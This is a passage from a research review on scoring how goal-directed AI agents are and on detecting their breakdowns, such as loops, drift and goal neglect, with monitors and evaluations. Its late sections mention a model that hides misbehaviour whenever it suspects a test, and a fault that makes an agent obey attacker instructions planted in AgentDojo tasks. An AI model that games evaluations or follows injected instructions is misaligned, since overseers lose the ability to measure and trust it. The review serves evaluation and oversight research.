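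A single agent can drift in this sense too. One agent needed an actress's name before it could move on to the next part of a question. Its first search returned the name, but it ran three more searches about the same film. It may have stopped keeping track of the larger question, or it may not have detected that it already had the name, which would be a failure of feedback.

Shen and colleagues added a supervisor that could see the overall goal, and tested it on a group of five agents with different roles. The supervisor read each message one agent passed to the next and could add guidance or send the message back. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the correct one.

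| Supervision | Average score | Agent turns per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained supervisor at every handover | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained supervisor at every handover | 47.8 | 11.9 |

The untrained supervisor made the group perform worse and more than doubled the group's work, much as the overcautious verifier had. Training changed this by rewarding the supervisor when the group's final answer was right, which tied its job to the shared goal.

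The trained supervisor may have raised the score by supplying better ideas rather than by correcting drift, because it was a newer and stronger model than the search agent in the single-agent tests. But the group gained most on questions that required several pieces of information, where an agent has more chances to get caught up in a subtask and lose track of the main task. The average score rose from about 36 to 46 on those questions and fell from about 51 to 50 on questions that needed only one piece of information.

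## Scores for how goal-directed a system is

The drift scores from the investment fund apply only to an agent that trades stocks in pursuit of a known goal. Four other measures are meant to apply more widely. Each compares a system's behaviour with an alternative, such as acting at random or making full use of its abilities.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which acts to reach a goal, rather than a device, which only reacts to its inputs. They start by treating the two as equally likely and then apply Bayes' rule to the path the system takes:

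P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

In their test, a system moved around a grid with walls and four balloons. The researchers worked out the best moves towards each balloon from every square. They modelled an agent as making one of these moves most of the time and erring otherwise, and averaged over the four balloons and every possible error rate. They modelled a device as choosing its move from a table, based only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. They averaged over the roughly 10¹⁴ such tables, again allowing for errors.

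When the system went straight to a balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The probability that it was an agent was therefore 940/941, or about 0.999.

| Path | Probability that the system is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Almost 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that is 36 steps away | 0.99999 |
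| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

These numbers measure confidence that a system is goal-directed, not how goal-directed it is. The system that wandered to its balloon got a higher probability than the one that went straight there, because its longer path provided more evidence. The random mover fitted both descriptions badly, and it counts as a probable device only because the device description fitted slightly better.

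The calculation needs a record of the system's behaviour, a model of its surroundings, a list of possible goals and a list of possible devices. The result can depend heavily on these lists. In one run, the system headed for one balloon and then turned off towards another. The calculation showed that it was almost certainly an agent if agents were allowed to switch goals occasionally, but that a device explained the path better if they were not.

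For systems outside the grid, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving more weight to goals and devices with shorter descriptions. A thermostat is then a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo would probably count as an agent even without search, because the goal of winning at Go is much shorter to describe than the network's weights.

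### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for the degree to which a system is goal-directed, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better an observer can predict the system's actions by assuming it pursues a utility function than by assuming it acts at random. For a known utility function, the calculation has four steps.

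1. Choose the utility function *U* and the decisions to examine.
2. For each average utility the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything else about the system.
3. From these policies, take the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of predicting every action with equal probability.

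For a single choice, the policies in step 2 all have the same form:

π_β(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a*′))

The sum covers all the available actions. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At 0 it treats all actions alike, and as β rises it chooses the best one more and more often. If there are *n* actions and the system picks action *a* with probability π(*a*), its score in bits is:

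MEG = the maximum over β of Σ π(*a*) × log₂(*n* × π_β(*a*))

Suppose an agent chooses among four doors, one worth 1 and the others worth 0. If it picks the best door 70% of the time, the best prediction gives that door a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The score is then 0.7 × log₂(2.8) + 0.3 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.64 bits.

| How often the agent picks the best door | Best-fitting β | MEG |
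|---|---|---|
| Always | Infinity | 2 bits |
| 70% of the time | 1.95 | 0.64 bits |
| 25% of the time | 0 | 0 bits |
| Never | Minus infinity | 0.42 bits |

The last row matters if damage replaces the agent's goal. Suppose the agent always picked door A before the damage and always picks door B after it. Its score for the old goal drops from 2 bits to 0.42 rather than to 0, because MacDermott and colleagues let β take any value from minus infinity to infinity. When β is minus infinity, the predicted behavior is that the agent avoids door A and picks each of the other three equally often, which is a better prediction than picking all four equally often.

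As a result, the damaged agent, which never picks door A, has the same score as an agent that picks it about 61% of the time. As an optional fix, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. The damaged agent would then score −0.42.

Observers often don't know what a system's goal might be, so MacDermott and colleagues also define MEG for a class of utility functions, as the highest score for any function in the class. If the class contains one function for each door, the agent scores 2 bits both before and after the damage. If the class leaves out the function that favours door B, the score again drops to 0.42 bits.

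A class of utility functions can also be too broad. If it includes every utility function over the system's own actions, any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the top score. This is Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues define utility over things in the world, such as whether a mouse gets cheese. The score then depends on which things the observer chooses, and it can be misleadingly low if the system's goal concerns something else.

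MEG does not reliably distinguish ends from means. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its score over all goals for tomorrow is at least as high as its score over all goals for next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome, but cannot conclude that tomorrow's result is the system's final goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal beside a cliff, in a wind that sometimes blew it towards the edge. An agent that always moved optimally scored 37.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 to 21.4 when they enlarged the goal. The agent pursued the larger goal just as well, but more policies could have reached it, so success was weaker evidence of pursuit. The score over a class of goals stayed between 32 and 36, because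 the agent kept heading for the nearest part of the goal, and a utility function that valued only that part predicted its moves well.

Random moves sharply lowered the score for the real goal. An agent that usually moved optimally but made a random move 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the real goal, compared with 26.1 for the class. This is probably because MEG models a goal-directed agent as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An agent that errs at random will sometimes step off the cliff, so its behavior looks only weakly directed at the goal.

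Calculating MEG also requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to become impractical in complicated environments. They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places.

### How many goals a policy would suit

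Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare ways of generating a policy at random, so they don't have to name a goal.

- Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random for each situation.
- Uniform reward sampling gives everything in the environment a random reward and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for those rewards.
- Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but gives a meaningful reward to only a few things, so a good policy has to look further ahead.

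A policy's score is the ratio of its probability under a more goal-directed method to its probability under a less goal-directed one, for example:

*G*(π) = P(π | reward sampling) / P(π | policy sampling)

Suppose a corridor leads left to one box and right to three boxes, and each box has a random reward. The best box is on the right three-quarters of the time, so reward sampling has a 0.75 probability of producing the policy of going right. Policy sampling has a 0.5 probability of producing it. Going right therefore scores 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and going left scores 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

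The example also shows that the score can underrate a goal-directed agent. An agent that goes left because it badly wants what is in that box scores only 0.5, although it is just as goal-directed as one that goes right. The score is higher for policies that suit many possible goals, and these policies often keep options open.

These probabilities are too hard to calculate directly in most environments, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on policies from both methods. If it gives a policy a probability *p* of coming from the more goal-directed method, the score is *p*/(1 − *p*). In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in place, which policies that pursued rewards did less often than random ones.

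A harder test used a simulated taxi that has to pick up and deliver a passenger. Xu and Rivera changed about 70–80 of the 500 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers gave the altered policies roughly the same score as the originals. In a further test, swapping each move for its opposite made no difference to the scores. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers might be measuring something else, such as how often a policy stayed put. They also questioned whether the test defined incoherence well, but a score is hard to trust if it is roughly the same whether the taxi delivers passengers or drives in circles.

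They also tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies to predict every token in a set of maths problems and others to predict only one random token per text, as a rough equivalent of sparse rewards. A classifier that read the models' activations could tell the two kinds apart, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. It also placed models trained on ten tokens per text between the two. The classifier had therefore learned to recognise a training method, but the experiment does not show whether that method makes a model more goal-directed.

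### Performance compared with capability

A low MEG score can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own capabilities would allow:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

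Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Towers made from random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and the model's towers would average 18 cm if it used its full ability to measure blocks. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 without building the tallest possible tower. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's capabilities.

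The researchers estimated capabilities by testing each part of a task separately. For the tower, they asked the model to find the height of one block with a measuring tool whose readings typically varied by about 10%, though the model could reduce the error by measuring repeatedly. The researchers recorded how far off its answers were, then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

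Everitt and colleagues used three other tasks. In one, the model knew the heights of the blocks and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers while some of its actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages appeared. The last task combined everything, including the measuring.

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results could not rule out that they were fully goal-directed.

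Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them and built a poor tower. This resembles goal neglect, since the model could state the task's requirements and had shown that it could meet them.

The score also differed from task performance. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high scores because they built about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when that was their only task, but they did no better than the others on the larger task, so their scores were lower. Everitt and colleagues found that the length of the text did not explain this drop in performance.

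The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, in a test of whether a model would rebuild a tower of blocks after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the measuring task, but not to the level its capabilities allowed.

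The method assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tests. If it doesn't, the researchers underestimate its capabilities and its score comes out too high. The method also works only for tasks that divide naturally into parts, and the model has to understand how the parts fit together. A low score may reflect a competing goal, since developers may have trained these models to give short answers, and repeated measurements make an answer longer.

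The researchers left out runs in which a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but leaving them out may have removed some cases in which a model had lost its goal completely.

### Whether the scores are objective

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring agency requires first making choices that the system does not determine. They start from a definition with four conditions: an agent has a boundary, causes its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. An observer has to make a choice to apply each condition.

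- Boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- Cause. Whether a system causes its own actions can depend on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- Goal. An observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing exactly that.
- Adaptation. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs counts as adaptive only if the observer treats those differences as adaptation.

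MEG makes the problem with goals easy to see. Suppose the weather is cold half the time and warm the other half, and two thermostats each control a heater. One thermostat works, and the other is stuck on.

| Thermostat | MEG for a comfortable room | MEG for having the heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Stuck on | 0 bits | 1 bit |

When the score is measured over a class that contains both goals, both thermostats score 1 bit. An observer can tell that one is broken only by deciding in advance that the room's comfort is what matters.

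One reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame and still be reliable. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from their speed relative to the ground, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers could prefer the frame that best predicts or explains behaviour, but they leave open how to do this. Their argument is also purely philosophical and doesn't formally define a frame. The argument seems to show that a score is incomplete unless researchers state their choices, but not that the score is useless.

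Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, and their critique includes several cases that are awkward for MEG. In one, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is always 0 when a system cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every way of behaving counts as equally goal-directed.

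The objection is weaker if MEG measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does. The mouse may badly want cheese, but its behaviour in that maze can't show it. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking capability into account, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help with cases like this. In the empty maze, though, the mouse could do no better than random movement even if it used its full capabilities, so Everitt and colleagues' formula would divide by zero. A better remedy is to put the mouse in a maze where its choices matter.

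Their case of two mice is harder to answer. If the mice are competing for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG leaves out this kind of reasoning because it treats everything outside the system as an environment that behaves according to fixed probabilities. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with several agents, without trying to identify each agent's goal.

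Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not automatically solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, because that method uses activations rather than weights and did distinguish between its two kinds of training. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their classifier may have been unsuitable, but they think the deeper reason is that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

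Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to treating these scores as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only where those assumptions hold. In their study of the maze-solving language model, Arghal and colleagues responded to the critique by combining a behavioural score with readings of the model's internal activity.

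## Whether the scores can detect a breakdown

A score that describes a healthy system well can still miss when the system breaks down. Researchers have tried three other ways to detect a breakdown in an AI agent: looking for disorder within a run, comparing many runs of the same task, and comparing the agent's actions with its internal activity.

### Disorder in an agent's tool calls

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, define a meltdown as a change from coherent, if mistaken, work to incoherent behaviour, such as looping over the same tool calls, contradicting earlier observations or inventing results. To find when a meltdown starts, they calculate the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls with the formula that Conant and Ashby applied to a regulator's outcomes, using each tool's share of the five calls as its probability. The meltdown starts at the first step where the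 entropy is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier.

| Last five calls | Entropy |
|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 bits |
| Two tools, one of them four times | 0.72 bits |
| Three tools, two of them twice | 1.52 bits |
| Four tools, one of them twice | 1.92 bits |
| Five different tools | 2.32 bits (1.61 nats) |

An agent therefore sets off the alarm only if it uses at least four different tools in five calls. The detector misses the looping that Khanal and colleagues include in their own definition, because an agent that calls one tool over and over has an entropy of 0. It would also flag a programmer's assistant that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and searches the web for the error message, which is a sensible way to fix a bug but has the highest possible entropy.

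Khanal and colleagues collected 23,392 runs from ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. Newer models have since overtaken these ten. On tasks that would take a person at least two hours, the detector found meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but in no more than 4% of any other model's. These two models also completed the largest share of the work. Llama 3.1 8B had a meltdown rate of 0%, though it succeeded at only 8% of the longest tasks.

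Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control. They say these agents call the same tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments, but that would lower the entropy, which depends only on which tools the agent uses. A simpler explanation is that strong models use a greater variety of tools. To decide between these explanations, somebody would have to read the runs and label the real meltdowns. Khanal and colleagues left that for future work, so nobody yet knows how many of the alarms are correct. The software also stopped any run in which an agent made the same call with the same arguments three times in six steps, so few long loops could have appeared in the data.

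Loops are easy to detect directly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a program that compares each call's tool and arguments with the last 20 calls, and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat only if the result is also the same, so an agent that keeps checking a download and sees a new percentage each time doesn't trigger a false alarm. In one of its examples, an agent counting groups of servers ran the same search three times and got the same server each time, because it never marked that server as visited.

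None of these methods would have detected the failure of the Vending-Bench agent that kept writing that it would move on to the next day, because they compare valid commands and the agent issued none.

### Errors that differ from run to run

An agent that makes a different mistake every time probably isn't pursuing a wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to divide a model's error into two parts:

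error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Hägele and colleagues used several versions of this formula. The easiest one to calculate by hand gives the chosen option a 1 and every other option a 0, then adds up the squared differences from the correct pattern. Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A.

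| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each option equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 70% of the time, each other option 10% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

This makes the score hard to use for detecting damage. If damage reduced the model in the last row to guessing at random, its error would more than double, but its error-incoherence would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The problem is worse when a task has a single pass-or-fail test. If a model passes with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. A coding agent whose success rate dropped from 90% to 10% would therefore appear far more coherent. Anyone using the score to look for damage would also have to track the total error.

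Hägele and colleagues studied what kind of mistakes healthy models make, rather than how to detect a breakdown. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now superseded, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Most clearly, they found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

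Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but as size increased, bias shrank faster than variance. The networks seem to have learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

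Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance without changing bias. This could help diagnose a failure, because averaging would correct random mistakes but not a consistent wrong goal. It is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepts this. RobertM also argues that the results for model size are mixed and lean against the paper's emphasis. In one set of tests, Google's Gemma 3 models became more coherent with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replies that coherence has a complex relationship with size but an extremely robust one with length.

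The finding about length has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, even if the model's pursuit of its goal had not changed. The experiment cannot rule this out for multiple-choice questions. The same pattern in coding tasks is harder to explain this way, though longer work may also allow more ways to go wrong.

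RobertM also says that the paper assumes away AI systems that deliberately deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the system misbehaves during the runs that researchers measure. If it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, researchers would have no error to divide into bias and variance.

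Error-incoherence can only be calculated from many runs, but a breakdown like those in Vending-Bench happens within a single run. A member of the paper's team suggested calling the measure "cross-sample error-consistency", and the team had not studied whether the errors within a run are related.

### Comparing moves with an internal map

Arghal and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves through mazes with the map they decoded from its internal activity, to distinguish losing a goal from having an inaccurate map. They first examined the moves alone. The model made more wrong moves in larger mazes and in those with more walls, which might only reflect limited ability. But rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, as it would have if the model were repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

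The decoded internal map explained more of the model's failures in mazes with few walls, where 88.4% of its wrong moves were right according to the map, than in mazes with the most walls, where 37.4% were. Across all moves, 82.5% were right on the decoded map and 86.9% were right in the real maze, so the real maze predicted the model's behaviour better than its supposed beliefs did. Some of the mismatches probably came from the classifier rather than the model.

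Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to read the model's next ten moves from its activity. After the model had reasoned, the decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It was much worse at longer plans, at best getting all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Because the researchers trained the decoder on the moves the model went on to make, it cannot identify a plan that the model formed and then failed to carry out.

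Reasoning also lowered the classifier's accuracy at decoding the map from about 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model was now mostly computing its next move. A monitor that treated such a drop as a sign of a lost goal would raise a false alarm every time this undamaged model finished reasoning.

In another test, Arghal and colleagues put a key in the maze. When the key opened a door blocking the way, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong, but 75% of those took it towards the key. On an open grid, roughly half of all moves bring an agent closer to any given square, so the key seems to have attracted the model.

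A maze with two equally short routes gave similar evidence. The model picked up a useless key on one of the routes in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would have done so in about half. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key was competing with the goal rather than replacing it. The researchers found the preference for the key from the moves alone, because their classifier had no category for keys and could not have shown one on the map.

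### Five breakdowns and five measures

The table applies these three measures, MEG and the capability-adjusted score to five simple breakdowns. The entries are for complete breakdowns that start in the same way in every run and leave the agent able to perceive its surroundings. D marks a result derived from how the measure works, and T marks a test result. The MEG values are for an agent that scored 2 bits before the breakdown by always picking the best of four doors. Doing nothing counts as picking one of the other three.

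| Breakdown | Entropy of tool calls | Error-incoherence | Decoded map and moves | MEG for the original goal | Capability-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | No alarm (D) | 0 (D) | Goal on the map, no moves to compare (D) | 0.42 bits (D) | Low (D) |
| Random action | Alarm likely (D) | 0.5 with four options (D) | Moves fit the map only by chance (D) | 0 bits (D); fell sharply with 10% random moves (T) | 0 (D) |
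| Repetition | No alarm (D) | 0 (D) | Goal on the map, moves ignore it (D) | 0.42 bits (D) | Low (D) |
| Replaced goal | No alarm (D) | 0 (D) | Goal on the map, moves lead elsewhere (D); moves alone revealed the pull of the key (T) | 0.42 bits (D) | Low (D) |
| Known goal not acted on | No alarm (D) | 0 (D) | Goal on the map, moves ignore it (D) | 0.42 bits (D) | Below 1 although the model did well on separate tests (T) |

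An agent acting at random is likely to trigger the alarm. Khanal and colleagues supplied six tools besides the one that ends the run, and an agent choosing randomly among those six would use at least four different ones in 56% of sets of five calls.

Entropy, error-incoherence and MEG all distinguish random action from the other four breakdowns, but give those four identical values. Combining them would not help much, since an agent that has stopped working would get the same three scores as one competently pursuing a different goal. The capability-adjusted score would drop in every row, so it could show that something was wrong but not what. It might miss inaction and repetition if researchers left out unfinished runs, as Everitt and colleagues did.

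All three tested results come from undamaged agents. The agent that made 10% of its moves at random did so because MacDermott and colleagues designed it that way.

### Interventions that would separate the breakdowns

An agent that always opens door B may be repeating itself, or it may want what is behind the door. No score based only on its choices can distinguish these cases, because the choices are the same in both. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish agents that only appear to have a goal from agents with a mechanism that stores one. Four interventions would distinguish most of the breakdowns in the table from one another.

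- Move the contents of door B to door C, in view of the agent. An agent with a new goal should follow them, one that repeats itself should keep opening door B, and one that acts at random should carry on as before.
- Order the agent to take one step towards its original goal. If it has lost only the ability to start, it should take the step correctly and then stop, as patients with auto-activation deficit do.
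- Ask the agent what its task requires, then point out what it has missed. If it knows the goal but isn't acting on it, it should give the right answer and may begin to comply, as some healthy people did in the letter task.
- Devalue the outcome, to see whether the agent is still acting for its sake.

The agent's own account is the weakest of these sources of evidence. An AI system with a new goal could still state the old one, so researchers would have to check whether its behaviour changed after the correction. Devaluation could also clarify the case of the useless key. A model that took the key only because it saw no harm in doing so should leave it alone if researchers told it that picking up the key would end the game.

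### Tests on agents that researchers broke

Researchers have deliberately damaged or disrupted agents in several recent experiments, but they have mostly measured whether the agents completed their tasks. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) did the most direct damage in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*. They picked one of a model's weights at random, flipped two of its bits for a whole run, and compared more than 4,300 such runs with more than 2,400 undamaged ones.

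Some breakdowns were obvious. In 11.3% of its damaged runs on AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-27B had a "token storm", repeating one token until it reached its output limit, and it never recovered. AgentDojo is a set of tasks in which agents use tools and may read instructions planted by an attacker. When the damage led the model to write a malformed command, it still completed the task in 24.4% of cases, often because it detected that nothing had changed and tried again. In other runs the model wrote fluently and issued valid commands that did the wrong thing.

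One fault made the model more likely to serve an attacker's goal. Rubey and colleagues chose a fault that had already caused the model to obey an attacker once, then tested the damaged model on all the AgentDojo tasks. The attacker's instructions succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, and in workplace chat tasks they succeeded 92% of the time, up from 57%. But the model also completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, up from 56%, so someone who checked only those would have seen no damage. This fault was unusual, since random faults as a group hardly changed the attackers' success rate.

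*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) comes closer to validating a detector. Dubey disrupted runs at known moments, making agents loop, drift from their goal or work from corrupted information. The monitors were trained only on healthy runs, using each step's text, timing and tool use and how confidently the model predicted its words. In four of the five sets of runs that included goal drift, the main monitor detected 66–86% of drift cases. It detected 48–100% of loops, depending on the set, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document.

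The monitors missed agents that stopped without giving an answer. A five-line check for an answer in the final step caught all seven. The monitors also needed fitting to each agent. One fitted to a Qwen model raised false alarms on 75% of a Llama model's healthy runs and detected failures no better than chance, but the same method worked well once Dubey refitted it to Llama. Such a monitor detects unusual behavior rather than a loss of goal-directedness specifically, so damage that made an agent *more* persistent might also set it off.

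Asking a language model to read the record is not a reliable alternative. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, introduced ten kinds of fault into the software around groups of agents, then asked five models to identify them. The strongest, DeepSeek-v4-pro, included "infinite loop" among its three best guesses for only 2 of the 25 runs that had one. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, did so for 12. The researchers had checked that each of these runs contained at least three identical calls, so a program that counted repeated calls should have found them all. Giving the models a fault-free run of the same task for comparison helped them identify some faults, such as an overloaded memory, but not a safety check that had wrongly let a request through.

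Two experiments tested a measure of goal pursuit on a system that researchers had altered. Xu and Rivera's classifiers did not detect the taxis that drove in loops. Arjmandi's shadow plan detected the loss of an agent's stored plan, but not whether the agent had given up a goal. Nobody appears to have shown that a general score for goal-directedness can detect deliberate damage to a language-model agent, let alone identify which breakdown the damage caused.

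Testing whether the scores can detect a breakdown would need several copies of one agent, each with a different known breakdown, along with an undamaged copy and one with random damage of the same size. The people calculating the scores should not know which copy is which. The altered Qwen model that obeyed attackers more often would be good to include, because the damage did not show in its success at ordinary tasks.
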